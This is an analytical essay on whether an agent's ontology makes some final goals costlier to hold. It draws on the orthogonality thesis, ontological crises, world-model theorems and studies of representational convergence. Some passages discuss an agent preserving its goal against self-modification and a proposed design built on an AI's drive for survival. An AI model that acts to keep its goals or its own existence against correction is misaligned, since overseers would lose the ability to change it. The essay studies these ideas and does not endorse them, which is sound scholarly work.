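# Whether an agent's learned ontology constrains the goals it can efficiently hold

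## The claim, the reply and four kinds of cost

An agent that acts on the world needs some model of the world and a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far the model limits the goal. Take a warehouse robot that has learned where each box stands, what it weighs and how long a forklift needs to move it. Its owner wants as many boxes as possible on the loading dock by noon. The robot already tracks boxes and the dock, so it can measure its progress by counting the boxes on the dock. Suppose the owner instead wanted no two boxes sent by a married couple to stand side by side. The robot has no concept of a sender or of marriage. It could perhaps learn both and then pursue the new goal as effectively as the first. The dispute is about what extra resources that would take, and whether the robot would need them more than once.

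An agent's world model is the part of it that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. Its ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables the world model uses to describe the world. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor likens an ontology to a database schema, the plan of tables and columns that determines what a database can record. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step to something else. Clearing an aisle is not a final goal for the robot, because it does so only to let boxes pass. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) writes a final goal as a utility function U, which gives every state in the ontology a number, and the agent looks for actions that lead to high numbers. On this definition a goal cannot exist without an ontology, because U applies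 only to the states in that ontology.

Most of the debate starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In its original form, the thesis did not imply that all goals are equally easy to hold or to build into an agent. The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very complex goal needs memory to store it and processing power to apply it to decisions, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

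*Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for almost any final goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent faces no extra difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Trouble keeping the goal, or building a successor that shares it, would count against the strong form, but failure at a goal no agent could achieve, such as making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero, would not.

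The argument against the strong form starts from the claim that an agent can hold a goal internally only if it can express the goal in its own ontology. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which avoids heat and cold but cannot want a job, because nothing in the worm represents one. (The claim doesn't cover goals that an outside observer ascribes to the worm, such as spreading its genes.) The second step is that capable agents all have to predict the same world, so they end up with world models, as *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues, and with broadly similar ones. Goals that refer to things in this shared ontology would then be easy for all of them to hold, and other goals would be hard. This leaves a weaker orthogonality, in which nearly every goal is possible but some are harder to hold than others. Taylor goes further and holds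 that goals shift as intelligence grows without converging on one goal, which she calls obliqueness. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* likewise treats parts of what we call values as entangled with ontology.

The middle step is the most open to objection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is also an argument against orthogonality, but if it carries over to machines, agents with different needs would learn different ontologies, and how efficiently they could hold a given goal would vary from agent to agent.

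Defenders of the strong form can grant that the marriage goal adds some overhead for the robot, but reply that the overhead is small and fixed. A capable agent that lacks a concept can learn it, as it learns thousands of others during any hard project. Once it has the goal in its own terms, it plans like any other agent. Competent agents constantly work out how to achieve one goal on the way to another without spoiling a third. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* calls this a ubiquitous idiom of cognition, so one more target should add little. If the overhead is c and the agent's total resources are R, the share lost is c/R, which goes to zero as R grows, provided c stays fixed. Whether c stays fixed depends on what it measures.

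### What the overhead consists of

One thing an agent needs is a specification of the goal. Its natural measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. Write K(G) for the description length of a goal G, and K(G | W) for its length given a world model W. For the loading dock, K(G | W) is tiny, since a pointer to two existing variables and an instruction to count will do. For the marriage goal it is much larger. Taylor reads strong orthogonality as a statement about such lengths:

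K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + constant

"Constant" here means a number of bits that does not depend on the agent's intelligence or its goal. Taylor objects that values which reuse parts of the agent's mental architecture have shorter descriptions, so for some goals the total is less than the sum. Writing the two programs side by side gives a rough upper limit on the total. But an agent also needs something to connect the goal to the world model's predictions, and nothing guarantees that this connection is equally short for every pairing of goal and world model.

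Bits take few resources to store, but even a goal with a short description, such as the one-sentence hash goal above, can take a great deal of computation to pursue. Computation per decision is therefore a separate cost. The robot, for example, must check who is married to whom each time it sets down a box. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) centres its case on this cost. An agent built from a separate world model, planner and reward function can swap one goal for another freely, but it has to plan afresh at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Engineers mostly avoid this by training a policy that maps situations directly to actions. As *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains, the training takes a lot of computation, but each later decision takes very little. This makes the agent less flexible, since a policy learned for one reward may be really bad for another.

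A "constant" amount of computation can mean either a fixed number of operations or a fixed fraction of an agent's resources. A billion operations per decision is half the computation available to an agent that can perform two billion, but only a thousandth of that available to one that can perform a trillion. A fixed fraction, such as five per cent, doesn't shrink as the agent's resources grow. This distinction came up between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the comments under the Arbital article. Yudkowsky was ready to call orthogonality true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter test, in which efficiency approaches 100 per cent as systems become more sophisticated. Among the ways orthogonality might fail, he listed the possibility that useful algorithms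 are fundamentally optimisers of sense data, and that directing them to other goals takes a constant fraction of an agent's resources. Such an agent would pass Yudkowsky's test if the fraction were small, but would fail Christiano's however small it was.

Thinking longer does not help an agent that lacks the relevant information. The robot cannot deduce marriages from the weight of boxes; it needs data about them and training on that data. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that when reward alone shapes a system from end to end, its implicit world model learns what bears on that reward and cannot recover what it ignored. An agent could guard against this by learning everything that might matter to some possible goal, but the essay argues that this would take a prohibitive amount of resources. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version denied that any of this affects the orthogonality thesis,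 which is only the claim that the various agents can all exist. The same commenter found it obvious that, with equal compute, an agent with one goal would end up knowing more metallurgy and an agent with another would know more about prime numbers.

"Constant", for a missing concept, would mean a fixed, finite amount of extra training that does not grow with the agent's other abilities. The amount might well shrink, since a better learner needs fewer examples. The exception is a concept too large for the agent to learn with any amount of training. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that such concepts exist, because an agent smaller than its world has to compress the world. One commenter replied that conceptual complexity is part of the goal's tractability, so the strong form of the thesis was never meant to cover these cases. This reply saves the strong form but removes much of its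 content, because if the difficulty of every awkward concept is counted as part of the goal's difficulty, no difficulty could ever count as extra. Yudkowsky insists in his article that the thesis should be true in practice and not by a convenient definition of the problem.

The last cost comes from further learning, which can replace the ontology an agent's goal was defined in. Suppose the warehouse does away with boxes, and the robot's new world model tracks loose items on belts. Even the dock goal, which the robot could hold efficiently before, now refers to nothing. De Blanc gives the example of an agent trained in classical physics that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. He proposes looking for a map φ from the new ontology O₁ back to the old one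 O₀, so that the old utility function U applies to new states through the composition U∘φ. The map takes each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, and de Blanc chooses it so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor that an agent believes to have four positions and then finds to have five. The agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end. A simple search program, started from random values, kept settling on different answers. The best of ten runs matched the old right end to the new one, so the goal survived, and it matched the new middle position to roughly half of one old position and half of another. The search needed repeated runs even though the two ontologies had only nine states between them, and De Blanc says the method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. Taylor doubts that any satisfactory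 method exists within the constraints of the problem as he set it up.

Even if the translation cost is constant for each ontology shift, the total grows without limit if the shifts continue. The cost is one-off only if the agent's ontology eventually stops changing or someone does the translations in advance. De Blanc imagined programmers who specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before turning the agent on, but they would have to know the family beforehand.

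### Weaker agents and rarer agents

A cost can make an agent with a given goal less capable or make such an agent less likely to arise, and it can do one without the other. If a goal takes 100 bits more to specify than a rival goal, the extra bits fit into thirteen bytes, a negligible amount of memory for a superintelligence. But suppose that agents arise as if by a random draw of programs in which each additional bit halves the chance. Solomonoff's theory of induction rests on this assumption, and Taylor appeals to it. Under it, the agent with the longer goal is rarer by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The processes that produce real agents may not resemble such a draw, however. For example, a designer who wants the longer goal can write it in.

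The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Arbital's version requires that at least one agent in the whole space of designs pursue a given goal, regardless of what people are inclined to build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals may be hard to produce. Taylor thinks forecasters should care more about the strong form of the thesis than the weak one, because correlations between intelligence and values will show up in the agents people actually build.

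When agents compete, a loss of capability can also make an agent less likely to prevail. In the same exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano offered a toy model in which the more productive of two projects takes over the world. If productivity varies at random by about a factor of two, a project with a five per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. He called a loss of this order "regrettable but far from catastrophic", and noted that it grows with more competitors, or with more time for luck to average out.

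Bostrom describes a further effect, in which the agent changes the goal itself. If part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process and is unlikely ever to make a difference, the agent has an instrumental reason to discard it. A robot that hardly ever handles parcels from married couples might drop the marriage rule to avoid the lookups.

### Goals of feasible complexity

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends Bostrom's thesis but first says that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, will not remain efficient. Other goals are too unwieldy. Armstrong imagines a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, and an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. The first example involves a cost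 in bits and the second a cost in computation per decision, and he excludes both. His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of "feasible complexity" and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

He uses "can exist" to mean either that such an agent is possible in theory or that humans could build one if they could build an AI at all. To argue for the theoretical reading, he imagines a being with impossibly large resources and some goal G, which sets out to design an efficient agent with goal G that could run in our universe. Anyone who denies the thesis has to claim that this being cannot succeed. This is a strong argument that such an agent can exist, but even the best agent the being could design for G might be slower than the best possible agent for some other goal.

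Armstrong makes a weaker claim about agents that humans could build, which is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals, within the same two limits. He describes two ways this could be wrong. Under Convergence, all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds that very unlikely, since designers who saw it coming would work against it. Under Incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. He concedes that his arguments are weaker here and that some possible goals may be out of reach in practice. The claim about ontologies is closer to Incompleteness, but it says that an ontology makes some goals harder to hold efficiently, to varying degrees, rather than impossible to hold.

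Armstrong gives no threshold for feasible complexity and does not say in whose terms to measure it. A machine that has learned from a civil registry could express the marriage rule in one line, while one that has learned from forklifts would need much more work to express it. Because a goal can be feasible in one ontology and infeasible in another, how widely even the restricted thesis applies depends on how much the ontologies of capable agents differ.

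## Do capable agents learn the same world model?

The case against strong orthogonality depends on capable agents sharing an ontology. If each agent instead built its own, and these differed as widely as the ontologies of the civil-registry machine and the warehouse robot, then for any goal, some agent's ontology would already contain the right concepts. A designer could start from that agent, which could pursue the goal with no loss of efficiency. The orthogonality thesis requires only one such agent per goal, so it would hold even in its strong form.

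If agents must converge on much the same ontology to predict well, an agent can't make an unusual goal efficient to hold just by adopting an unusual ontology. It would either predict badly or have to maintain the usual ontology as well. The goal would therefore be harder for any agent to hold efficiently.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can agree on everything observable but share no internal structure. A goal refers to the variables inside a model, so two agents could make all the same predictions and still differ in which goals they can hold efficiently.

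### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent able to reach many multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. The environment in their proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action a in a state s leads to a state s′ with a fixed probability P. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate P̂ of every such probability.

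The agent receives a goal as an input and then acts on it. A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain simple ones together, so that "reach the shelf, then lift a box, then return to the dock" has a depth of three, and a goal can also offer alternatives joined by "or". Two numbers describe how good the agent is. The first, n, is the greatest depth of goal it can handle. The second, δ, is its regret: on every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then compute estimates that satisfy

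|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a probability of one half, if the agent has a regret of 0.1 at a depth of 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. The same bound holds at a depth of 901 for an agent with a regret of 0.9, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. So even a bad agent must know its environment well if it has any reliable success at very long tasks.

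The observer extracts the model by having the agent choose between two bets. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned the probability that it can lift a wet box, and the observer doesn't know it. The observer sets a goal that involves 100 attempts. The robot can meet it by turning left first and then succeeding at most r times, or by turning right first and then succeeding more than r times. The robot can't change its odds of lifting a box, so its best move is to choose the turn that goes with the likelier result. The observer raises r from 0 to 100, watching only the first turn each time. The robot turns right while r is below the median number of successes, and left once r reaches it. If it switches at 70, the probability of a successful lift is about 0.7. An imperfect agent switches somewhere near the median, which is where the error in the bound comes from. Repeating the procedure for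 every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained, and with goals of depth 50 it fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Goals deeper than 50 made little further difference. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, each agent planned with an explicit model, which the extraction method couldn't access. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method, not whether agents built without a model form one.

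The theorem doesn't apply to purely myopic agents, which care only about the result of their next action. To do as well as possible, such an agent needs to know which action makes the desired result most likely, but not how likely. A second theorem shows that no procedure can recover even rough limits on the probabilities from its choices. For other agents, the first theorem guarantees little about rare events because it limits only the absolute error. An agent can be wrong by a large factor about something that happens once in a million tries, or ignore it altogether.

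Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the true state, provided their regret is below one half. The goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if they referred only to the agent's observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

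The theorem assumes that someone has already divided the world into states, and both the goals and the recovered probabilities use that division. If two robots pass the test, the observer will recover nearly the same table of probabilities from each, but can't tell from it which variables either robot computes with. One might track boxes and the other patches of light and dark, as long as both kept enough information to act well. The robots could also disagree about causes. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y. An agent can be optimal for every goal in that environment without knowing whether X influences Y or the other way round. The theorem therefore shows that capable agents share a model of transitions over a given set of states, but doesn't settle whether they represent those states with the same variables.

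Within that set of states, the result favours orthogonality. An agent with an accurate table of transitions can plan for any well-defined goal over those states without gathering more data. The agents in the theorem also take their goals as inputs, so they can already pursue many goals. The theorem applies to an agent with a single final goal only if the steps towards that goal are varied enough to require the same range of skills.

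### Similar representations in trained networks

Evidence about vocabulary has to come from inside the agents. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data and tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows cast by the world. They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer internal descriptions work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best description, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

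A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation. Each network has its own axes, so the numbers from two networks are not directly comparable. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network places close together. To compare vision with language, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of each image among the images and of each caption among the captions. The score is the average share of neighbours that an image and its caption have in common. Identical neighbourhoods score 1, and unrelated networks score about 0.01.

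Huh and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that those that did well on more benchmark tasks also resembled one another more. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, even when they had learned from text alone. But the similarity scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reported that vision and language models converge on common meanings, including subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

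*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the hypothesis. It found that the size of a network distorts similarity scores. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers look more alike on many measures, even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more pairs produce more chance matches. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two sets of inputs, recorded the scores that arose by chance, and counted only what exceeded them. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of the overall arrangement of inputs. Networks still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

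Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When the collection contains more cars, the nearest neighbour in a vision model is a car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed strongly in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood was set to one per cent of the collection, whatever its size. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among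 the most recent language models, better results on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with closer alignment to vision models.

That last finding depends partly on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with detailed descriptions written by people. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with alignment to a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with alignment. The best pairs of vision and language models had alignment scores above 0.3 on clean captions, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. However, these tests used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they measure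 the same coarse agreement as the earlier tests.

Poor captions might also explain some of the missing detail. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that a single caption is a noisy record of a scene, so two models that represented the scene identically would still seem to differ. This makes the measured scores too low, but it probably can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words and found that agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models then reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement found between vision models on a measure that ranks all the distances between items, and 83 to 92 per cent on one that mostly reflects the broadest differences.

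In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining gap to the data. For example, two captions about a small bird on a branch can be almost identical while the photographs look nothing alike. They tested the models on analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the United Kingdom". Every language model they tried ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 per cent of the time. They prove that a linear map can take one model's concepts to another's only if such relations carry over too, so no linear map fits here. They expect the mismatch to persist however large the models become, because pictures and words contain different information.

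Training method also affects whether models learn the same representation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models must learn the same representation up to a rotation. The two kinds of data they learn from must depict one world, and the examples that training pulls together must relate the same states of that world in both. The paper's own text encoder, with 109 million parameters, aligned better than language models 660 times its size trained to predict the next word. If training method can outweigh that much scale, greater capability alone is a poor guide to how similar two models' ontologies will be.

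Comparing a model trained only on images with one trained only on text is a severe test of convergence. Capable agents in the same world would probably learn from both, and models trained on similar data give closely matching results. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But these models have similar architectures and learned from much the same internet text. Huh and colleagues concede that developers' shared preferences and available hardware may produce some of the convergence, and that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge at all. The orthogonality thesis is about all possible agents, and a few dozen networks from one engineering tradition are a small and uniform sample.

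Similar neighbourhoods also don't guarantee shared concepts. Two networks can both place spaniels near terriers without either having a variable for "dog" that a goal could refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similarity between representations doesn't establish what they represent and may partly reflect spurious correlations.

### Variables that other agents can recover

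The AI researcher John Wentworth has long defended the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. He and David Lorell have proved narrower results about latents, which are variables that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it observes. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Their latents may still be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

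Two conditions matter. Under mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Under redundancy, either observation is enough to work out Λ, with at most a small uncertainty of ε bits:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion carries no further information about a distant one.

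If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, then Bob's determines Alice's. Each observation alone reveals Alice's latent, so it is part of what the two observations have in common, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common. When both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that Alice's latent must be redundant if it is to be determined by every mediating latent Bob might use. Bob's latent could just be X₁, or just X₂, so each observation alone must reveal Alice's.

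They work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Bob explains the flips by the coin's bias, while Alice tracks only whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Bob's latent mediates exactly, because once he knows the bias, he can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. Alice's latent is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that Bob can work out Alice's majority from the bias with at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

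Alice can't work out the bias if she knows only that heads was more common, since it could be 0.6 or 0.9. Her latent isn't natural, because knowing the majority doesn't make the two batches independent. The bias is much closer to being natural, since either batch is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. Anyone whose model fully explains how the two batches are related must therefore have variables that approximately determine the bias, even if they have no word for it.

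Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only where some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observation alone, and the two observations are independent given that quantity. Shared genes help explain why tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but the genes can't be determined from either man's height. Two agents could explain the correlation with different variables, and neither would be guaranteed to recover the other's.

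The guarantee also concerns what information a latent contains, not how hard that information is to extract. Suppose every part of a machine carries the same 300-digit serial number, and Bob's latent is a scrambled version of it, produced by a one-to-one function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The number is still a function of Bob's latent, but nobody could compute it in a reasonable time. The theorem allows such a latent, although an agent that needed to predict quickly would avoid it. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, which the theorems don't depend on, for why real agents might use natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, which suits an agent with little room to pass information along. It is also the largest variable that each observation reveals, which suits an agent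 that can't rely on any single observation.

### Common concepts and open ones

The best candidates for concepts common to all capable agents are quantities that leave evidence in many places, such as temperatures, lasting properties of objects and the positions of large things. An agent that explains how that evidence fits together has the information to work out the quantity, whatever variables it uses. The experiments on trained networks make broad categories, such as cars and birds, candidates too, at least for networks of the kinds people now build. The loading-dock goal uses only concepts like these, so any capable agent that has to predict what happens in a warehouse should be able to hold it efficiently.

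The results don't settle whether capable agents will agree on finer distinctions within a category, where vision and language models already differ, or on rare events, the direction of causes, or anything that appears in only one source of data. Agents may or may not share the concept of marriage, for example. A civil registry and a stack of tax returns each reveal who is married to whom, so an agent that fully explains how the two sets of records are related must be able to work out the marriages. An agent that predicts only the weights and positions of boxes doesn't need the concept, however good its predictions are. The concepts that capable agents share therefore depend on how much of the world they all have to predict, as well as on how well they predict it.

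Convergence in this sense gives agents a shared minimum of concepts, but any of them can have more. The argument against strong orthogonality also requires some goals to be inefficient for every capable agent to hold, and a shared minimum doesn't establish that there are any. If becoming more capable means predicting more of the world, every capable agent learns concepts like marriage and can efficiently hold goals that use them. The goals most likely to remain inefficient are those whose concepts don't help predict anything, such as a preference for 10,000 particular boxes that someone picked by tossing a coin.

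## Paid to make paperclips: the argument that the extra cost is small

A strange goal can involve a familiar concept. Hardly anyone wants paperclips for their own sake, but most people know what a paperclip is and could find out how to make one. Yudkowsky uses this goal in his main argument for strong orthogonality, in the Arbital article on the thesis. He asks the reader to imagine an alien who comes to Earth and credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make.

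People would then need to work out how many paperclips would result from some policy π₀, and to find a policy π for which that number is high. Neither task requires a new kind of thinking. They would have to decide where to get steel wire and how to build the factories, as manufacturers do for any other product. Yudkowsky adds that people wouldn't forget to harvest food and eat it, even with paperclips as everyone's top priority, because they could still see which other activities help them make paperclips.

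The answers to the two questions don't depend on the alien's payment or any other reason for asking. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could ask the same questions and act on the answers, so its planning would be no harder than that of the people in the story. Yudkowsky generalises this to any utility function U. If people, or superintelligent versions of them, could find a way to score highly on U in return for a huge payment, then an agent that values U for its own sake "can be at least that good at achieving" it.

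Armstrong argues along similar lines from threats and jobs. A person with a gun to their head will work hard on the details of a task they care nothing about, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Since people pursue a much wider range of things as means than as ends, Armstrong proposes building the gunman and the victim into a single program. One part measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the rest if there is none. The rest is a capable AI that values its own survival above all else. The measuring part doesn't have to be particularly intelligent, but it must be able to detect progress.

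### What counts as the goal's own difficulty

Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that there is "no extra difficulty or complication in the existence of an intelligent agent" with a given goal, "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". By tractability he means only how hard it is to find actions that bring about the desired outcome in the world. Impossible goals aren't counterexamples, because people paid to pursue them would fail too. The thesis doesn't cover goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

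A goal's tractability doesn't include how hard it is to keep the goal or pass it on to a successor. If an agent had trouble doing either with paperclips but not with kindness to all sapient life, that would count against the strong form. It would also count against the strong form if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, because this blind spot would limit its intelligence, while an agent working for money wouldn't have that limit.

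Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. If it considered rewriting itself to promote the welfare of sapient life, it would predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips, so it would decline. A sceptic in the comments replied that this gives agents a reason to preserve their preferences but doesn't show that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. Researchers have designed self-modifying agents that keep whatever utility function they start with, but as of early 2017 the computing time of the latest designs grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who rejects orthogonality in favour of one inevitable goal has to explain why such designs could become efficient for that goal but not for paperclips. Christiano thought the only robust argument for orthogonality applied to agents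 with unlimited computing power and had no bearing on efficiency.

*Orthogonality thesis proof that strong form does not hold* challenges the "at least that good" claim with situations where wanting the goal is a handicap. Suppose someone inspects every agent's program and melts the paperclips of any agent that wants them for their own sake. An agent working for money would then do better. One reply was that the agent that wants paperclips should rewrite itself to work for money too. Another was that the strong form holds wherever results depend only on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on its program. The counterexample limits the thesis but doesn't favour any particular goal, because an inspector could penalise kindness in the same way.

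### One more target at the end of the chain

The payment story compares two agents that both make paperclips. A different objection compares the paperclip maximiser with an agent that has a more useful final goal, such as acquiring resources. This hoarder might be much better at acquiring resources than an agent that wants them only to turn them into something else. If so, the agents that succeed in the real world would all be hoarders.

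Yudkowsky's reply, in Arbital's article on instrumental goals, depends on how an agent breaks a large task into smaller ones. Let U₀ be the number of paperclips in the universe. The maximiser works through a series of subgoals, each serving the one before:

- W₁: get matter under its control
- W₂: explore the universe to find that matter
- W₃: build interstellar probes
- W₁₀: gather all the materials for one probe in one place
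- W₂₀: lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart carrying titanium
- W₂₅: move the left controller upward

Each subgoal is defined so that achieving it doesn't undermine the goals above it. For instance, there are many ways to get matter under control, but W₁ includes only those that leave the expected number of paperclips, E[U₀ | W₁], high.

A hoarder's final goal, U₁, is to acquire resources and keep them. It still needs the probes, the rails and the controller, and it still has to stop its work on one subgoal from ruining another. The only work it avoids is checking that the matter remains usable for paperclips. If each of the 25 subgoals took the same amount of work, one more of the same size would add 4 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because an efficient planner seldom needs to consider its final goal. It can lay track without thinking much about what the titanium is for.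 It has to look further ahead only when its options include something drastic, such as building an independent superintelligence that just wants to lay track, and a hoarder would have to rule that out as well.

Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to the worry that an agent with no curiosity would be bad at science. He argues that anyone who can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips has found a better policy for making paperclips, and a maximiser at least as clever would find it too. He also points out that the best chess programs search for the move that gives the best chance of winning. They protect the queen when that helps, and don't contain rival agents that always protect the queen or control the centre.

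The argument requires most of the work to be independent of the final goal, and Christiano doubts that it always is. In his comments on the Arbital article, he suggested that at some level of organisation a system's behaviour might have to reflect its goals, and that there might be no way to direct generic behaviour towards a goal that isn't already built into it. In that case, a system that devotes only a billionth of its storage and internal communication to its goal could not use the goal to guide its smallest parts. A complex goal would also need more room than a simple one. An agent could store a pointer to the goal instead, such as wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope, but even the pointer might take more room than the simplest goals. Christiano offered this as a way orthogonality could fail and gave no evidence that it does.

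Yudkowsky's chain also describes an agent that plans, whereas many trained systems rely on learned habits. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that these habits are efficient partly because they fit one reward. The chain suggests which habits would become less useful if someone gave such a system a new goal. The habit of moving a controller should still be useful, but habits closer to the top of the chain, such as looking for particular materials, might not be.

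Some goals do need checking at every level. Yudkowsky's example is a future full of flourishing and fun, which might require an agent to make sure that none of the computations it runs along the way are sentient. He argues that even if this took 5 per cent more computation, the agent could just do the extra computation. A subagent that gathers resources with 5 per cent less computation but never gives them back is not worth using for an agent that needs those resources.

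The 5 per cent figure is only an assumption. Christiano warned in the same comments that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. Yudkowsky's example also answers only part of the objection. It gives an agent with a demanding goal a good reason to accept the overhead, but doesn't show that the agent could keep up with an independent hoarder that has none. The overhead would recur at every decision, so its effect could build up over a long competition.

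### Who knows what a paperclip is?

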